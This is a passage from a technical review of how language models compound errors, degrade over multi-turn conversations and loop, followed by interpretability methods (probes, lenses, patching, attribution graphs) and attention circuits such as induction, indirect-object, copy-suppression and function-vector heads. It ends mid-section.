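When a model answers a yes-or-no question before giving reasons, its first token can determine which answer the rest of the text defends. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a certain state and college ever existed, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT got 40% of the answers right and GPT-4 got 17%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4,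 for instance, wrongly stated that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745.

The group then put each false claim to the same model in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%, including the claim that 13 divides 9,677. So the models had written claims that they could identify as false when the earlier answer was not in the prefix. The percentages may be too high, because the correct answer to nearly every check was "no", so a model biased towards "no" would score well.

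When "Let's think step by step" was added to the question, answers no longer began with a verdict. The error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, and to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a false claim that it could identify as false when shown the claim separately.

Current reasoning models write out their work before answering by default, so they don't have to settle a hard question in one token. They can still go wrong in the middle of the work. *Know When to Stop* (2026) summarises two recent findings: models spend much of their reasoning on checks that rarely catch an error, and longer reasoning sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In more than 67% of the latter cases, the model expressed doubt about its approach before abandoning it. The same kind of phrase that rescued the Qwen3-4B solution can therefore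 also lead away from a correct one. (A later section asks whether written steps determine the answer at all.)

### Repetition that reinforces itself

Repetition can make a small effect grow. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that each time a sentence appears in the prefix, the model becomes more likely to write it again. The effect was stronger for sentences that were initially probable, which are the ones greedy decoding selects. Once another repeat is the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it until the probabilities change. Sampling can break the loop because it sometimes selects a less probable continuation. If each repeat has a probability of 0.95, the model has a 5% chance of leaving the loop on each round and takes 20 rounds on average to leave. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) confirms that random sampling weakens the effect considerably.

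Loops became less common as models grew and their training data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that they have returned in reasoning models. Reasoning texts contain a lot of backtracking and rechecking, which gives a model many chances to repeat itself. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, both open and closed. The loops usually began when the model was stuck on a problem. The model then attended mostly to the first and most recent tokens, and because the recent text was already repetitive, it kept repeating itself.

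### Early replies in a conversation

In a chat, the prefix also contains the model's earlier replies. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising. For a problem about melting snowballs, the user might first ask "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and give the numbers later.

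Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their score with the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

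The models could still do the tasks. The score on a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early, and then relied on it after new information arrived. Repeating all the user's information at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, compared with 91 when the same information came in one message. Since the model had all the information by then, the remaining gap suggests that its earlier replies were still lowering its score.

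Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this on five models, some of them recent. Revealing the instruction gradually lowered scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). They then replayed the finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. The edit turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures.

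Some of those failures might have succeeded on a plain rerun. In a control with 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, the edited versions scored 0.358 higher than unedited reruns, so the content of the replies mattered there. Replacing one reply at a time helped at least once in 64% of 237 conversations that had gone badly. But when the group repeated 60 of the most influential single edits, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs. A model's own replies therefore cause part of the problem, but deleting all of them is a poor remedy.

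Real conversations show a similar decline. On patients' medical questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 on first questions and 59.0 on the next ones, although these may simply be harder. Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait for missing information and then answer as it would if given the complete instruction at once. The model's accuracy on gradually revealed tasks rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

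### Exposure bias

Because of teacher forcing, a model is trained only on prefixes from real texts during pretraining. The text it generates may contain kinds of mistakes that those prefixes didn't, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) bounds the resulting error. Suppose the average error per token is ε on prefixes from the reference distribution. Over T tokens, the total expected error then lies between Tε, if errors don't spread, and something on the order of T²ε, if each error makes all later ones more likely. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that range is from 1 wrong token to roughly 100.

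Exposure bias doesn't fully explain snowballing, because the false prefix can be a familiar one. In human writing, a statement like "No, 9,677 is not prime" usually comes before a factorisation, so even a perfect predictor of human text would tend to produce a factorisation next. A loop of forty identical sentences is a better example of exposure bias, since few real texts look like that.

Reinforcement learning reduces the mismatch because the model trains on its own responses, including their errors. It can then learn what to do after a mistake, at least on the kinds of problem it practises. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues similarly proposed training models on examples where an apology and a correct solution follow a wrong one.

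### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that errors must accumulate in any autoregressive model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives his argument as a formula. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that n tokens are all correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.37. For n = 1,000, it is about 0.00004. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them.

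Errors aren't independent if one wrong token makes others more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model, not fitted to data, in which the failure rate grows by a constant factor at each step because earlier errors stay in the prefix. This is worse than LeCun's assumption for a text that already contains an error, but it doesn't affect a text without errors. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong, but errors come in runs of five. A new run then starts at only about 0.2% of positions, and the chance that 100 tokens contain no error is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Because snowballing concentrates errors in fewer texts, the average error rate is a poor guide to how many texts are error-free.

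The second assumption matters more. A model can't delete a token, but it can write "But wait" and correct the claim, although *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes early errors as something the model itself can't roll back. If the model repairs nine errors in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.001 per token, and the chance of a correct result after 100 tokens rises to about 0.90. But over 10,000 tokens, the chance is again about 0.00005. A fixed repair rate only delays the decline, so a model that succeeds on very long outputs must have a much lower rate of lasting errors.

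Reasoning models evidently recover from some of their errors. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 12,198 tokens per AIME 2024 problem and got 63.5% of the answers right, with no outside help while it wrote. At e = 0.01 without recovery, the formula predicts a success rate of about 1 in 10⁵³. To match the actual result, lasting errors would have to occur at only about 1 token in 27,000. Many of the tokens are harmless wording, and the score counts only the final answer, so the solutions may contain many mistakes that made no difference or that the model later dropped, which the formula doesn't account for. Evidence suggests that self-checks often miss errors, so recovery is unreliable, but a model can still benefit from catching a minority of its mistakes.

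For the long programs and formal proofs that models write in 2026, correction often comes from a compiler or proof checker that rejects a faulty version. Its error message enters the prefix, where the model can use it like any other text. If each independent draft has a 37% chance of being correct, ten drafts will include at least one correct version 99% of the time, but something still has to identify it. Ko and colleagues found that once they removed the first cliff token, 64 fresh attempts always included a correct one, but they too needed a way to identify it, and they used answers they already had.

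## What can attention maps, probes and interventions show?

A model's output alone can't show whether it had already represented "accountant" when it wrote "an". Researchers therefore examine the model's attention weights and hidden states, or change them and see what the model writes. The results can support three claims that are easy to confuse: that a hidden state contains some information, that changing the state can alter the output, and that the model uses the information when it runs normally.

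Future tokens can be decodable from a model's hidden state even if the model has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it adds two to the last number each time. Anyone who knows the sequence can work out from the hidden state at "4" that "10" will come three numbers later. But the model computes only "6" at that point, and gets to "10" later by adding two to "8".

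| Claim | Evidence for it | In the counting model |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains the information | A small classifier can read it from the state | True of "10" at the position of "4" |
| Changing the state can alter the output | The model writes something else after the change | With the state from "14" in place of the one at "4", it writes "16" |
| The model uses the information in normal running | Removing or swapping it has the predicted effect, and the effect doesn't depend on unnatural states | True of "4", false of "10" |

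### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each position. The model computes these weights anyway, so obtaining the map takes almost no extra work. But a token with a high weight doesn't necessarily affect the output. In the counting model, a head at "4" could put 90% of its weight on "2", but if later layers didn't use what it copied, the next token would still be "6".

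Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as judging whether movie reviews were positive or negative. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They found that neither was reliably true. For example, one network gave a high weight to "waste" in a review that complained about a "waste of time". When Jain and Wallace replaced the network's weights with others that favoured "was", the output was still 0.01, which means strongly negative.

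*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replies to Jain and Wallace. It accepts that attention agrees poorly with the other measures, but rejects the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks that kept the original predictions while attending differently, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

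Wiegreffe and Pinter then used both the original and the alternative attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights (on a scale from 0 to 1). On a similar task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones. They conclude that attention can provide an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises later research, including the argument that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

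The experiments on both sides used fairly small recurrent networks. A transformer's attention weights are harder to interpret, because the hidden state at each position already contains information from earlier tokens, and because many heads put most of their weight on a first token that contributes almost nothing. Attention maps are still useful for deciding what to test. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used them to look for heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B. Three heads put at least 95% of their weight on the word that set the rhyme. Replacing their outputs with those from a poem with a different rhyme had almost no effect. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads made the model switch to the other rhyme 46% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole hidden state.

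### Probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. High accuracy shows that the states contain enough information to predict the property, but the probe may perform much of the computation needed to extract it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels. The labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity:

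| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate at predicting parts of speech, but the linear one gives better evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

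In the counting model, a probe can predict "10" from "4" by recognising "4" and memorising which number comes three places later. It would learn random labels for the same numbers just as easily, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

Even a selective probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. But in synthetic tests, probes also scored well above chance on properties that the researchers had added to the data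 as random noise.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding U to the hidden state h after an intermediate layer k, as if that layer were the last:

p = softmax(U hₖ)

The result shows which tokens rank highest partway through the network. In the counting model, "6" might become the top-ranked token at layer 20 of 30. This would show when the model settles on the next token within a single pass, but it would not be evidence of a plan for "10".

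The lens can give misleading results when an intermediate layer stores information in a form that the unembedding doesn't fit. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, therefore train a correction for each layer, a matrix Aₖ and a vector bₖ:

p = softmax(U(Aₖhₖ + bₖ))

In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the final output better and more reliably than the logit lens. Because it involves training, the tuned lens could in principle pick up information that the model ignores, but causal tests by Belrose and colleagues indicate that it relies on features similar to those the model uses. (A later section covers a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* treats as an upgrade of the logit lens.)

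### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers have to change a hidden state to find out whether it affects the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces a hidden state, or part of one, with the corresponding state from another run. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state or changes the strength of a feature, a direction in that state that represents a recognisable concept.

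Suppose a researcher patches the counting model by replacing its state at "4" with the one from "14". The model now continues with 16, 18, 20 instead of 6, 8, 10. The patch changed the third number through the two written before it, not by changing a stored plan. To check this, the researcher can make the same patch but keep "6" and "8" as the next two tokens. The model then adds two to "8" and writes "10" as before. If it had stored "10" at the position of "4" and read it from there later, the patch would still have changed the result.

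Ablation can miss a component that the model normally uses, because other components may compensate when it is removed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the attention heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to change one of its answers. They suspect that later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they kept the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many alterations to change the answer.

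Ablation can also do damage unrelated to the information under study, so researchers need a baseline. Hanna and Ameisen silenced and amplified features that represent a later word, and did the same to randomly chosen features. Silencing random features sometimes hurt performance too, but amplifying them never improved it. The improvements from amplifying the later-word features are therefore better evidence than the losses from silencing them.

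Probes can find information at a position where patching has almost no effect. This happened with rhyme information in most of the models in Ma and Rui's experiments, which a later section covers.

### States that a model never enters by itself

Suppose training left the counting network with a connection that makes it write "100" when the hidden state moves far enough in a certain direction, but ordinary counting never moves the state that way. A researcher who steers the state in that direction will get "100" and might wrongly conclude that the model has a representation of 100 that it uses for counting.

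*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can create an unnatural state. If a model's normal states fill a disc of radius r, one state might lie at the right edge, at (r, 0), and another at the top, at (0, r). A patch that combines the first coordinate of the right-edge state with the second coordinate of the top state produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × r from the centre. The paper also found that patching and related methods moved the hidden states of real language models away from their normal distribution, and it cites experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

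An unnatural state does no harm if its difference from a natural state doesn't affect later layers. Suppose an intervention adds a vector v to the hidden state h, and W is the next layer's weight matrix. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and adding v changes nothing. The danger is that the new state may activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which may then produce exactly the output the researcher expected.

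In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions work for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. Switching them off showed which interventions had succeeded only because of them. The distance between an altered state and the nearest normal one didn't help to identify these false successes. When the task was to choose "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that", the false successes were, if anything, closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

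Methods that search for the most effective change were especially vulnerable. Liu and Chen tested one that learns which direction in the hidden state to replace to get a chosen answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways involved unusual activity in individual neurons, those pathways accounted for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the cases where the method succeeded.

Without planted pathways, the problem looked much smaller. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons, but only in a stress test where the search had to avoid the directions that carry the genuine signal, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary patching. The low figures are also uncertain, because the check is unreliable when every neuron stays in its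 normal range but the combination is unusual. An intervention that replaces one ordinary state with another is therefore better evidence of what the model normally uses than one that multiplies a feature many times over.

### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching a whole hidden state changes everything the model has computed at that position. Single neurons are a poor alternative, since many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a second network that imitates a feedforward block using features that are easier to interpret. For an input h, it computes

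z = f(W₁h + b₁)

y = W₂z + b₂

where f is an activation function and y approximates the block's output. Training pushes most entries of z to zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the feedforward blocks of an 18-layer model with a transcoder whose features can write to all later layers. On prompts where the original model had predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, the replacement chose the same token half the time. To study one prompt, the group adds the missing differences back as error terms and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The output then matches exactly, and the input to a feature t is a sum over everything that feeds into it:

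input to t = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of a source s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. An attribution graph draws each term as an arrow. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the group keeps only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote "Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so these paths are hypotheses about the original. To test them, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the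 original model, which weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model wrote "Sacramento".

Suppression meant setting features to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is an unnatural state. But general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the one capital the hypothesis predicts, so the swap is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step here.

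Predictions from the graphs are less reliable across more layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged quickly over further layers.

### What attribution graphs leave out

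Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They present these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, but the examples can't show how common those mechanisms are.

Some failures come from the transcoder. In one prompt, a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no interpretation and no incoming arrows. Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Researchers usually group related features by hand, which involves judgement and loses detail.

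Fixed attention weights are a more basic limitation. If the commas are put back into the counting model's text, the model has to predict "6" at the comma after "4", so a head must copy "4" to that position. An attribution graph would show an arrow from "4" to "6", but not why the head read "4" rather than "2". Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph showed that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the text, but not how it had found the name.

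Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention scores. If each hidden state is roughly a sum of features, a head's query-key score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, part of the score came from a feature on "Sally" that represents the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed that feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model wrote common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

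The extended method explains a head's score for each position, but softmax sets each weight relative to all the scores, so the weight on "4" also depends on the scores for "2" and every other token. Researchers still have to look by hand for the other tokens whose scores matter. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes another way to trace what causes a head to attend to a token. This method needs only one pass through the original model and no transcoder.

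## Which attention heads carry earlier words forward?

When a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model writes "Mrs" again, "Dursley" becomes a likely next word. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce this effect. A set of connected components that together cause a particular behaviour is called a circuit, and this one is the best understood in language models.

### Induction heads

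Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no feedforward blocks. In the first layer of a two-layer model, they found a head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. This previous-token head adds a mark to each position that identifies the preceding token. Several heads in the second layer, which they named induction heads, use these marks to find an earlier match. The prefix "Mrs Dursley saw Mrs" shows how, with each word counted as one token:

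| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Matches the current "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | follows "Mrs" | yes |
| 3 | saw | follows "Dursley" | no |
| 4 | Mrs | follows "saw" | no |

At position 4, the induction head's query encodes the current token, "Mrs". Its keys encode the marks, and position 2 gets the highest score because its mark shows that "Mrs" came just before it. The head then copies the value at position 2, which encodes the token there, "Dursley", to position 4, and this raises the logit of "Dursley". The same two heads make B more likely after "A B … A" for any tokens A and B.

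The circuit needs two layers. In the first layer, the key at "Dursley" can't contain anything about "Mrs", because no head has moved that information yet. A one-layer model can learn to raise "Dursley" after "Mrs" whenever "Dursley" occurs anywhere earlier, but it has to learn each combination from its training text. Elhage and colleagues tested whether induction heads follow a more general rule by giving them a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where learned combinations don't help. The heads still attended to the right positions. If the current token hasn't occurred before, they attend to the first token and do almost nothing.

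Real induction circuits are often more complicated. Elhage's group later corrected a software error and found that two induction heads in their model also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. This works because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding.

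### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, which shows how much the extra context helps. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared at the same time. During this rise, the models became much better at predicting repeated names in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

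Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so the group also intervened. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

k′ⱼ = α kⱼ + (1 − α) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "Dursley" contains information about "Mrs" without any previous-token head, and one-layer models showed the improvement too. The group also removed induction heads from small trained models with up to six layers. In those without feedforward blocks, almost all in-context learning disappeared. In those with feedforward blocks, induction heads clearly contributed, but the evidence that they accounted for most in-context learning was weaker. The group ran no such tests on its larger models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models consists of correlations and examples.

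*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the removal of induction heads in somewhat larger models. On a task with artificial sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model's performance dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Attention alone doesn't explain copying, however. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in a 70-million-parameter model, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the feedforward block in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. These numbers don't establish which component matters more, because a whole block is a bigger part of the network than one head.

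In larger models, the match need not be exact. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied repeated random tokens and also helped with translation, by attending to the foreign word whose translation should come next. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match loosely. With large attention weights, the circuit counts only exact matches, but with smaller weights, shorter matches also have some influence. The "Aunt Sally" experiment in the previous section is consistent with loose matching, because the feature that helped the heads find "Sally" is more abstract than a record of the preceding token.

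In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. When they removed the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The models needed the token-copying heads to copy nonsense strings, which have no meaning to paraphrase.

Training doesn't always produce many induction heads, though. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only four in models that had a separate, built-in copying component. Those models copied better, so induction heads seem to be one way to copy earlier text rather than a necessary part of a language model.

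### The indirect-object circuit

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" could be continued by copying either name, but only "Mary" makes sense. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the right name. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

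To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They ran the model on a second sentence with three unrelated names and took a head's output from that run. They then inserted it into the original run along chosen paths only, such as the path from the head straight to the logits or into another head's query. Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 heads of seven kinds:

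| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Mark it as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Find the first "John" |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Find the first "John" through the mark on the word after it |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Read from the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
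| Name-mover heads | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | "to" | Copy the name if the regular name movers are missing |

The duplicate-token and induction heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones that indicated a different position for the first "John", the model's preference for "Mary" fell almost as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Substituting outputs from a sentence that repeated a different name in the same positions had little effect. The model therefore computes something like a pointer to the word it should avoid, and uses that pointer two steps later to select which word to copy.

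Given "A B … A", induction heads usually promote B, which in this sentence would be "went". Later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a signal that "John" is a repeat. A head's behaviour on random tokens therefore doesn't fully determine its role in a sentence.

### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads and the feedforward blocks, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages taken from sentences with three unrelated names. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the logit gap. Removing any single feedforward block after the first layer's did little harm, but the model couldn't do the task when all of them were removed, so the 87% depends on those blocks as well as the 26 heads.

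A circuit can pass this test and still be missing important parts. When the group removed all three name-mover heads, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The largest mismatch was 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit gap, so the model must contain other components that can perform much of the same function.

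Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. They therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", in 23% of cases, compared with only 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This is good evidence for the repetition mechanism. But the model still preferred "Mary" in the other 77% of cases, although a strict rule against repeated names would have excluded both.

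### Heads that suppress copying

The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what one of them, head 7 in layer 10, does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers give "love" a high logit because it has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

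To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the group kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the scores of tokens the model is predicting that already appear in the text, and replaced the rest with averages. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The indirect-object sentences are a rare case in which the head's usual correction makes the right answer less likely.

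Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues saw. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" that reaches the negative heads, so they suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation to this change. An ablation can therefore make a head look less important than it is, even when no other head takes over its function.

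During training, models seem to learn to copy a repeated name before they learn to avoid it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested Pythia models, a series of open models with copies saved at many stages of training, on 34 hand-written prompts that contained the wrong name twice and the right name once. At their lowest point, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters chose the right name in 3% to 15% of cases, well below chance. In the smallest model, changing the hidden state at the second mention of the wrong name improved the answer at that stage but made it worse at the end of training. The repetition apparently promotes copying at first and only later helps the model avoid it.

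### Heads that carry a task

After "hot: cold, big: small, up:", the next word should be "down". A model can infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites, but it can't copy "down" from the prefix because the word doesn't appear there.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that carry this information. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then scrambled the answers in the examples, so that these no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. Heads that restored the right answer most, on average over many tasks, formed a set A. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

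v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the heads a in A

where ā(t) is the average output of head a on task t. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads, the group used ten heads. They added the vector at about a third of the way up the network when the model saw a single word and no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, plurals and French translation, rose as follows:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with the function vector |
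|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the models could answer after ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a prompt like 'When I think of the word "X", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of X 68% of the time with the antonym vector and almost never without it. The French vector sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence too. A function vector thus affects many possible later words without specifying any one of them.

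Function vectors can also work together with copying. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on sequences where the third item had to repeat the first. Without examples, accuracy was 1%. Adding a function vector raised it to 86%, while a random vector of the same length gave 0.5%. Removing nine heads that retrieve the required item cut the 86% to 13%, so the vector supplied the rule but other heads still had to find the item. The researchers multiplied the vector by 25, which probably produces an unnatural state, but general disruption is an unlikely explanation because random vectors didn't raise accuracy and removing the nine heads eliminated most of the gain.

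### Which heads matter for learning from examples?

Olsson and colleagues considered induction heads the likely source of in-context learning. An experiment by Crosbie and Shutova, cited in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026), seems to confirm this, since removing the top induction heads clearly hurt performance on several tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt argue that such results conflate two kinds of heads and two meanings of "in-context learning".

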